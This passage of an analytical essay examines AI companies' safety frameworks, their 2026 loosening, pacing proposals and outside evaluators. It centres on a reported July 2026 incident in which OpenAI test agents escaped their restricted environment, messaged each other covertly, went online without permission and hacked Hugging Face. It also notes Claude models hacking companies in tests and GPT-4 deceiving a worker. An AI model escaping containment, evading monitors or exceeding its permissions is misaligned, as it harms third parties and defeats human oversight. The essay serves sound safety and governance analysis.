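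Twelve cases are also too few to show what causes caution. If each of the five columns before the last had only two possible entries, there would be 32 combinations, so every case could have a different one. Chance can also produce a neat pattern. If four cases are cautious and four are careless, an irrelevant factor present in any four of the eight has a 1 in 35 chance of matching the division perfectly, in one direction or the other. Someone who considers 20 such factors has about a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The cases aren't independent either. Lederberg took part in both the planetary protection campaign and the Asilomar conference, and scientists who warned about later hazards knew what had happened at Asilomar.

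Anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case ended, and so may be tempted to describe the pressure as high wherever there was a disaster. A better sample would start from warnings, chosen without regard to how they turned out. The sociologist Allan Mazur came nearer to this than most. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he studied 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971, taken from an earlier researcher's list, so that later knowledge could settle many of them. He considered who first raised each alarm, what biases its main supporters had, and how the media covered it, and he concluded that some features visible from the start help to distinguish true warnings from false ones. His sample still leaves out every warning that never became a public controversy, including any that people quietly acted on and any that nobody heard.

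## AI companies' safety rules and the incidents of 2026

It is not yet clear whether the most serious warnings about AI are correct, because the harms they describe have not happened. Several frontier AI companies have written rules against such harms since 2023, and in 2026 some of their models caused less serious harm that the rules had not prevented.

### Rules that wait for a capability

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. By his account, no accident prompted the delay. The decision applied only to that model, however, and gave no guidance for later ones.

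An AI company's safety framework sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Level 1 covered models with no meaningful potential for catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed the Claude of 2023 at level 2, because it might give dangerous information but was hardly more useful than a search engine for finding it. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to pause training until they were.

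A company that tests too rarely could pass a threshold without noticing. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to test a model whenever its effective compute (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for tests that would give warning at about a sixth of the compute at which the danger would begin. Suppose a model trained with 10 units of compute falls just short of setting off the warning. The next test comes at 40 units, and the danger should begin no earlier than about 60. This works only if capabilities grow smoothly with compute and the guess about where the danger begins is correct, and nobody had the experience to check either assumption.

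The policy did once lead to stronger safeguards before anyone had shown they were necessary. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because it could no longer rule out that the model could seriously help people with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. The burden of proof was therefore on anyone who wanted to keep the weaker safeguards, much as Sweden's 1973 chemicals law placed it on manufacturers.

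The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework had two main thresholds. A model with "high" capability needed safeguards before release, but only one with "critical" capability also needed them during development. This assumes that a model below the critical level can do little serious harm while it is still inside the company.

With separate frameworks, a company that pauses also risks falling behind. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a remedy in 2023, but the companies kept their separate frameworks. Under the proposal, whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause certain work, and other developers would hear of it and pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The mildest version was voluntary and relied on public pressure.

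### Loosening the promise to stop

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that let it adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to check first that any adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to acknowledge it publicly.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy dropped the promise to stop training whenever safeguards fell behind. The new text separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and several of the most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry. In return, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

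The company gave several reasons. Its tests could not clearly show whether a model near a threshold had crossed it. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and companies probably could not meet the security standards for the highest levels without government help. Anthropic also argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

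Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had seen a draft. He told Time magazine the change was a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. The main change was in its expectation that competitors and governments would follow. A promise to stop is most useful once stopping has become expensive, which is about when Anthropic withdrew this one. Under the new policy, people have to decide case by case whether to stop, which is the position Thiokol's engineers were in the night before *Challenger* flew.

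Three US states have made parts of the frameworks compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue to spare smaller companies, according to Lawfare. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California lets each company choose the thresholds in its framework, so a company there can still loosen its framework as long as it publishes the change.

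### Six weeks of warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested on their hacking ability left their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models obtained some private data, but nobody was hurt. The incident was a real breach for Hugging Face, but it was closer to a near miss when measured against the harm people fear most, an irreversible loss of control over AI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot".

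The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI had intended many of them to work separately and without internet access, but they had found a way to leave each other messages. Several groups of staff saw signs of this before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission |
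| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opened an incident and fixed the weaknesses it knew of; tests then resumed |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion at Hugging Face was at its height, and nobody at OpenAI knew |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
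| 19–21 July | An alert led staff to the agents' activity; they linked it to Hugging Face and OpenAI announced this |

OpenAI's technical report describes the decision of 27 June, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises the report. At least two groups had therefore come across the message board before 5 July. But according to OpenAI, the leaders of that day's response did not know the board existed or how much the agents were communicating. They treated the outage as a security fault, repaired it, and restarted the tests.

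OpenAI considers it relevant that its automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That would have been valuable, but some OpenAI staff had noticed the behaviour about six weeks before. Most of the lost time was due to how people shared, or failed to share, information.

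OpenAI has been inconsistent about how much blame it accepts. Its blog post says some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but its technical report says they "could" have, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out.

These signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. On-call staff see many alerts that turn out not to matter, and people expect strange behaviour in a hacking test. But going online broke a restriction that OpenAI had imposed. Staff could have recognised this as a reason to stop the test without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face.

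OpenAI had also run the tests without the protections on its public products. When it later repeated them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that also lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Meta reported a similar case. The early frameworks had concentrated on what a model could do once it was released or stolen, but these models did their damage before release.

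### What changed afterwards

OpenAI paused part of its training and moved staff to security and safety work. It now requires that a model's written reasoning be monitored in all training and evaluation where the model can use tools and is at or above a set capability. It is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

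If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June staff continued because they saw no need to stop.

Such a rule will cause false alarms. Suppose only one severe alert in 50 is real and each false one stops a run for half a day. OpenAI would then lose about 25 days of work on individual runs for every real alert (49 × 0.5). That may still be a small loss compared with the delay after a real incident. Five weeks after staff traced the break-in to their own models, the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. Getting people to keep obeying the alerts after 48 false ones would be harder than accepting the lost time.

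The changes did not prevent another escape. Gioino reports that OpenAI disclosed one in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. The new controls may have been inadequate, or staff may have become quicker to notice and admit a failure. Either way, a second escape so soon suggests that the first was not a freak event.

Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's account. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis based on conversations with staff and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. But according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The May sighting, the 27 June decision and the 5 July response all came before that week, and the discovery of the break-in came after it. The analysis therefore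 explains very little about how the company behaved, although it explains a great deal about the models' behaviour.

In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) considered the limits of the investigation more alarming than its findings. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised some of OpenAI's practical repairs but found little reflection on its decisions or its safety culture. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general asked the company for further details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

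### From asking for brakes to using them

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic in June 2026 became the first frontier company to explicitly call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the break-in, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could make capabilities grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such work.

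The signatories wanted companies and countries to have the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. They argued that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved.

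OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a similar position in September. He told staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), citing Bloomberg. He said publicly that the shift towards safety would have downsides but would be worth it (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). He also ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, giving the work needed on safety as a reason (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026), whereas Anthropic went public in November.

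Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed how a group of agents could act together against targets nobody had given them. The incident had done little economic damage, but he feared that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group with greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He urged every frontier company to behave as if the incident had been its own. (A pause would have made little sense in 2023, in his view, because there was not much to learn from the models of that time.)

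His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. He thought some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

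In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five elements for a US law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. He also listed precautions that Anthropic had taken or was about to take. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

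Amodei wrote that the training delay was meant to give staff time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused it. If so, the delay was purely precautionary. It came nine months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause in such circumstances. The company had shown that it might pause without a rule, but outsiders could not have counted on this beforehand.

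### How much time does six weeks buy?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up almost half of it.

The delay looks much smaller from outside the race. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates of its effect from modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for the waiting periods assume that companies observe these periods throughout the rapid progress the group expects.

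| Measure | What it postpones | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days, as Amodei suggests for a law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
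| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, a six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay, because other research continues and its findings go into the run when it starts. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, at the point where one generation helps to build the next. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the training delay, but even twice the estimate would be less than a week.

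This estimate measures only one kind of benefit. Anthropic mainly wanted time for security and alignment, and a six-week delay could be worthwhile even if it doesn't change the date of anything, provided the resulting model is harder to steal or better behaved. People can only check whether it is after January. Amodei has said he would extend the delay if necessary.

Some readers doubted the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false announcement this public would probably bring out a whistleblower. Neither could check, but an evaluator with access to Anthropic's training schedule could probably have done so quickly.

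Amodei's larger position is that a full halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland disagrees with this too. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. It would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate an international agreement, and resume only if the negotiations failed. The two sides differ mainly on how close anyone is to knowing how to build a very capable model safely. Modest delays could make a difference if that knowledge is a year or two away, as Amodei hopes in his September essay, but would hardly matter if it is decades away.

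Amodei's case for staying in the race rests on what he calls the "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect is real and usually good. But candidates may also praise a practice because they think it will get them hired, and he considers even the best current standard far too low. By leading on capabilities, Anthropic also draws its competitors into a capabilities race.

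### Evaluators with a desk inside

Outsiders can verify a voluntary delay or a monitoring rule only by seeing the company's internal work, and embedded evaluators are meant to give them that access. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators station in banks. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR and Apollo Research, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

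The period that outside evaluators can examine may matter more than how much access they get. In August, METR and Redwood had raw transcripts and interviews but could not examine the weeks in which OpenAI's staff missed the warnings. A continuing arrangement should work better because nobody has to choose the dates in advance. An evaluator on site at OpenAI in late May might have asked what the team had done about the agent on the message board.

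People with access can still miss problems. The employees who led OpenAI's response on 5 July had authority to investigate, but did not know what their colleagues had seen. Six outsiders in a large company are also likely to miss a lot. Their advantage over most staff is that looking for problems is their whole job and they lose nothing if the company misses a product deadline.

For now the companies also decide which evaluators to admit and on what terms. Under Amodei's proposed law, every frontier company would have to admit evaluators, and the government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The AI Futures Project supports both ideas, although Lifland expects disputes over judgements of risk because the science of assessing it is so immature.

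### Evidence about safety culture

A regular, anonymous, published survey of all staff would be the best direct evidence of a company's safety culture. Instead, the public mostly has to rely on people who choose to speak.

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some employees thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

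OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned the training delay. Two dozen sources are enough to show that serious worry exists in both companies, but not how common it is, because worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The complaint about executives is more useful for judging safety culture because it concerns whether bad news reaches senior management, which is what went wrong at OpenAI between May and July.

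The July statement has far more signatories than a 2024 letter asking for protection from retaliation, which only 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. A copy of the July list from 28 July has 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 (about 24 per cent) were anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By early August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

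That hundredfold increase overstates the change in attitudes. Signatories of the 2024 letter accused companies of silencing their staff with confidentiality agreements, so signing it could damage a career. In 2026 the signatories asked the government for help, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within about a day, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It takes little courage to sign a statement that one's employer supports, but nearly a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names, which suggests that some were still uneasy about being seen to sign.

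A resignation is more convincing evidence of sincere belief than a statement alone, because the person gives up a job. Jan Leike, who co-led a team at OpenAI working on the control of future AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety culture had taken a back seat to products. He knew the company from the inside and gave up a senior post. But he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, and people who leave may have had unusual experiences or quarrels. A resignation can be evidence that a conflict happened, but colleagues who stayed may see that conflict differently.

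Independent ratings, unlike insiders' accounts, compare companies by the same measures. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger limits on AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall in its AI Safety Index. For the second time in a row, it gave no company above a D for plans to prevent catastrophe from AI more capable than people. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so openness and written policies raise a company's grade.

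Companies' reports contain facts that nobody else has. They are most believable where they embarrass the company, as with the May sighting, which OpenAI had reason to leave out. They are much weaker as evidence that nothing else went wrong. Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, said of AI companies in September that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models". He told Gioino and other reporters that the tests companies publish may not reflect how they use the models internally. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff had good monitors and a written incident plan, but a reader of its published policies could not have predicted that its on-call team would let the test continue.

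## How far the historical cases apply to AI companies

The historical cases can support an optimistic argument about AI companies:

1. Institutions have sometimes adopted precautions on theory alone, before any harm had happened.
2. Researchers can identify what made this possible.
3. AI companies have those conditions or can create them.
4. So AI companies can build adequate caution before a disaster.

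Institutions have acted on theory alone. Space agencies sterilised landers, biologists put off experiments, and Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards without proof that it needed them. But acting early does not guarantee adequate caution. NASA planned its lunar quarantine before anyone had walked on the Moon, yet the Apollo 11 crew opened their capsule's hatch in the Pacific, which could have released any lunar microbes on board. Where people acted on theory or analogy, the danger mostly proved absent or is still unknown, so few of their precautions have been tested against a real hazard.

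The conditions that produce early caution are less certain. The comparison of twelve cases tentatively suggests that early caution depends on who bears the burden of it. If so, AI companies are poorly placed to develop it, because caution is a heavy burden for them and most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Ordinary technology or an exception?

Kroll and colleagues think the lessons of older industries apply to AI because AI is an ordinary sociotechnical system, where people, organisations, incentives and machines together produce the result. Accidents can happen in such a system even when every part works as designed, so testing a model by itself cannot show that it is safe. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. The 737's version differed in important ways, but Boeing did not tell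 the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

OpenAI's 2026 tests support them on this point. The same models were far less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

The objection to dwelling on hypothetical catastrophes is harder to maintain after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. AI agents attacked a target nobody had given them, the sort of event that people worried about catastrophe had described. But the attack got as far as it did partly because staff did not pass on what they had seen, which is an old problem in safety science.

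Like Kroll and colleagues, Amodei thinks the risk depends heavily on how people run their organisations. In his November essay he wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even the best current practice falls far short of what superintelligence would need. If he is right, an AI company could adopt every practice of a well-run nuclear plant and still fail to make superintelligence safe.

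Korzekwa's survey of early action, published by AI Impacts in 2020, found that people preparing for a threat nearly always had some feedback. He offered two interpretations. Feedback may be common for threats in general, in which case people preparing for advanced AI would probably get some too. Or AI may be a rare exception, because the first serious failure to control a very capable system might leave no chance to try again.

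His sample cannot distinguish between them. None of the 19 cases he scored was severely short of feedback, but even if they were a random sample, up to about 15 per cent of all such threats could still be. The sample probably wasn't random, since people seldom start preparing for a threat when they can't tell whether they are making progress.

Events since 2020 support the first reading for some hazards. Developers now see models cheat, deceive and break out of restricted environments, and can test remedies. The second reading could still be right about the worst hazard if a much more capable model fails in ways that weaker ones do not. Amodei fears a group of agents about as misaligned as those in July but more capable. Developers can study that danger in advance, but a new kind of misalignment might appear without warning.

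### The nuclear industry as a model

Several people want AI companies to learn from nuclear power. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that a former safety lead at OpenAI thinks releases of frontier models need "layers of redundancy" and slow planning. Perrow would have objected that extra layers also add ways to fail. In an October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness pushes the others to follow. He thinks the nuclear industry had a similar problem and managed to regulate itself.

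Companies might cooperate on safety if an accident at any one of them could ruin them all. Suppose each of five companies has a 2 per cent chance per year of causing such an accident. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 9.6 per cent. If one company halves its own risk, the total falls only to about 8.7 per cent, but if all five do, it falls to about 4.9 per cent. Each company therefore gains much more from an agreement that binds its rivals than from its own restraint.

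The fear that one company's accident would hurt the whole industry is realistic. After Fukushima, Japan halted its plans for new reactors and Germany eventually closed all 17 of its reactors, as the think tank CNAS (2025) notes in a commentary. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point about Chernobyl in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), and added that he did not want his own field destroyed.

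Nuclear power is a poor example of caution before experience. American nuclear operators responded to their shared risk by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants and spreads good practice among them. One consultant says in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that INPO's oversight goes well beyond the federal regulator's. But the operators founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) likewise attributes the safety of existing reactors to decades of work that included extensive trial and error.

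INPO may be a better example of learning from a near miss than of building caution against a hazard never experienced. Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor but released little radiation, so it was much milder than the disaster people feared. The Hugging Face break-in could be a similar near miss for AI. INPO's success is also hard to measure, because federal rules became stricter after 1979 too. Futurism reports that some newer companies are avoiding requests to join INPO. An AI equivalent of INPO would have the same trouble with start-ups, and more with foreign developers.

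Critics think such comparisons mislead, especially those with nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites two experts who see nothing in the nuclear world like releasing a general-purpose, improvable capability to the public. The harm from AI may come after release, when people use a model at scale. The objection also applies to comparisons with nuclear power stations, because a regulator can shut down a reactor, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once a company has published its weights. Gibbons still finds the weapons analogy useful for one purpose, showing the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals.

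### What slowing down costs

The biologists of 1974 gave up some months of exciting research, whereas an AI company that stops could lose its investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace, and Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company had described a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that society should not rely on the industry to restrain itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. A critic of pauses, replying to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, thinks companies could probably keep existing models running during a halt but doubts that they would survive one financially.

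Rivals gain when one company slows down, which makes shared limits attractive. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such limits on contaminating other planets, and chemical producers accepted them under the Montreal Protocol. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other. They may be willing to slow down together, but an endorsement is easy to make.

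A second obstacle is that AI companies, unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, have no agreed way to calculate the risk. If a company adopted a numerical limit like COSPAR's, it would have no accepted way of showing that a model met it.

Without an estimate of the danger, people cannot agree on whether slowing down helps. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, without knowing where the edge is. He had first compared Amodei's plan to slowing to 50 km/h, though he thought the driver should stop. After reading about Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, he changed the figure to 85 km/h. He assumes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. In that case, the waiting periods would add only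 84 days.

The comparison depends on how far the driver can see. With a one-second reaction time on a dry road, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85 km/h and 28 metres from 50 km/h. If the edge becomes visible at 40 metres, a driver who has slowed to 50 km/h can stop in time, but one who has slowed only to 85 km/h cannot. In thicker fog only stopping works. Modest delays therefore help most if dangerous models give some warning, and Korzekwa's two readings differ on whether they do.

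AI also changes faster than the rules for earlier hazards did. Governments revised the Montreal Protocol eight times in its first 31 years, or about once every four years. A company that released a leading model every four months would release about twelve between revisions. A good safety record is also weaker evidence when the next model differs from the last. Companies can partly avoid this problem by tying rules to capabilities instead of particular models, as their safety frameworks do, but those rules work only if the tests measure the capabilities accurately.

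### Would a pause in 2023 have been useful?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked developers to stop training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable, for at least six months, but the leading developers carried on. The letter pointed out that society had paused other dangerous technologies. One of its examples was gain-of-function research, where pauses had not led to a settled norm.

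Amodei argues that the proposal made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

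Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment research based mainly on theory had achieved very little and may have misled people, and she expected research to suffer again during a pause. Biologists relaxed their recombinant DNA rules partly because of tests on real bacteria, which gives her view some support.

But researchers could still have gathered evidence during the six-month pause by studying GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* explains that the pause did not cover all AI research or systems already on the market. The institute's policy paper mentions a test in which GPT-4 deceived a human worker into getting it past a check meant to block bots. Testers had to help the model, so the test was weak evidence about autonomous AI, but it was relevant to deception.

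The Future of Life Institute wanted the pause to give government time to catch up, as well as to allow research. It made seven recommendations: outside audits, control of access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm, measures against model leaks, money for safety research, and standards for AI-generated content. Legislators could have acted on most of these without new findings from studying models.

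Earlier halts served both purposes:

| Halt | Length | What people did with the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | About 7 months | Organised a conference and ranked experiments by presumed danger | Containment rules |
| Enhanced bird flu, 2012–13 | About a year | Debated the research and reviewed two papers | No agreed rules among the researchers; government rules a month later |
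| US funding for gain-of-function work, 2014–17 | About 3 years | Commissioned studies of ethics, risks and benefits | A review panel |
| Larger AI models, proposed in 2023 | At least 6 months | Would have studied models and prepared regulation | Did not happen |

The most successful of these halts, in 1974, would have failed Amodei's test. Berg and his colleagues used the halt to write rules under which the research could continue safely while others gathered evidence, not to measure the hazard themselves. The results of the main animal tests came out four years after Asilomar.

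AI developers probably could not have done the same in six months. The biologists, most of whom depended on one funding agency, agreed on their recommendations in four days. California's law on frontier AI took effect almost three years after the pause letter. Companies might well have resumed with no rules in place, as the flu researchers did in 2013. The institute also wanted the halt to last until developers could ensure safety "beyond a reasonable doubt". Nobody knew how to meet that standard, so the pause could have lasted much longer than six months.

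Anthropic wrote its first safety framework without pausing and published it in September 2023, six months after the letter. But its most demanding promise, to stop training if safeguards fell behind, applied only to the future, and Anthropic dropped it before it had led to a pause. A joint halt in 2023 would have required companies to give up far less than one in 2026, and might have given them practice at stopping together.

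The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with starting a worldwide conversation about AI risk. The institute is judging its own work, and interest in AI was already rising quickly after the release of ChatGPT. Amodei is probably right that a pause would have taught researchers much less in 2023 than it would now, but it could still have given governments and companies time to prepare rules before they needed them.

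### Practices AI companies could adopt

Near-miss reporting has the best support, mostly from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The United States then set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA instead of the agency that punishes pilots. AI companies could share incidents in the same way, with protection for whoever reports them. Reports alone may not make people careful, since near misses often made people bolder in experiments, so each report should explain how the event could have ended in disaster.

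Limits fixed in advance, which Kent wanted for physics experiments, have moderate support. Kroll and colleagues describe a version that large technology companies already use to keep their services running. Engineers agree on an error budget, the amount of failure they will tolerate. A target of 99.9 per cent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a service has used up its budget, the team delays new features. Senior managers can often override the limit, but doing so has some drawbacks and requires a written review afterwards.

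Error budgets work partly because downtime is frequent, easy to measure and bad for business. None of this is true of a catastrophe that has never happened. Anthropic's abandoned promise also shows how easily a company can rewrite a limit when it becomes expensive. Kroll and colleagues accept that when safety conflicts with a company's interests, an outside force such as regulation has to make the limit binding.

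The cases of leaded petrol, Fukushima Daiichi and *Challenger* are good evidence that people who stand to lose from a precaution should not be the only ones who can order it. There is much less evidence about which other arrangement works. During Apollo, outside agencies had seats on the quarantine committee but agreed to rules that gave NASA a veto.

AI companies have moved only partway toward enforceable oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that President Trump and leaders of several companies signed on 29 September 2026. Each company is to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee consider the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a board can ignore the auditor. The Atlantic Council's *What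 could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Karpf makes a similar objection to embedded evaluators in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

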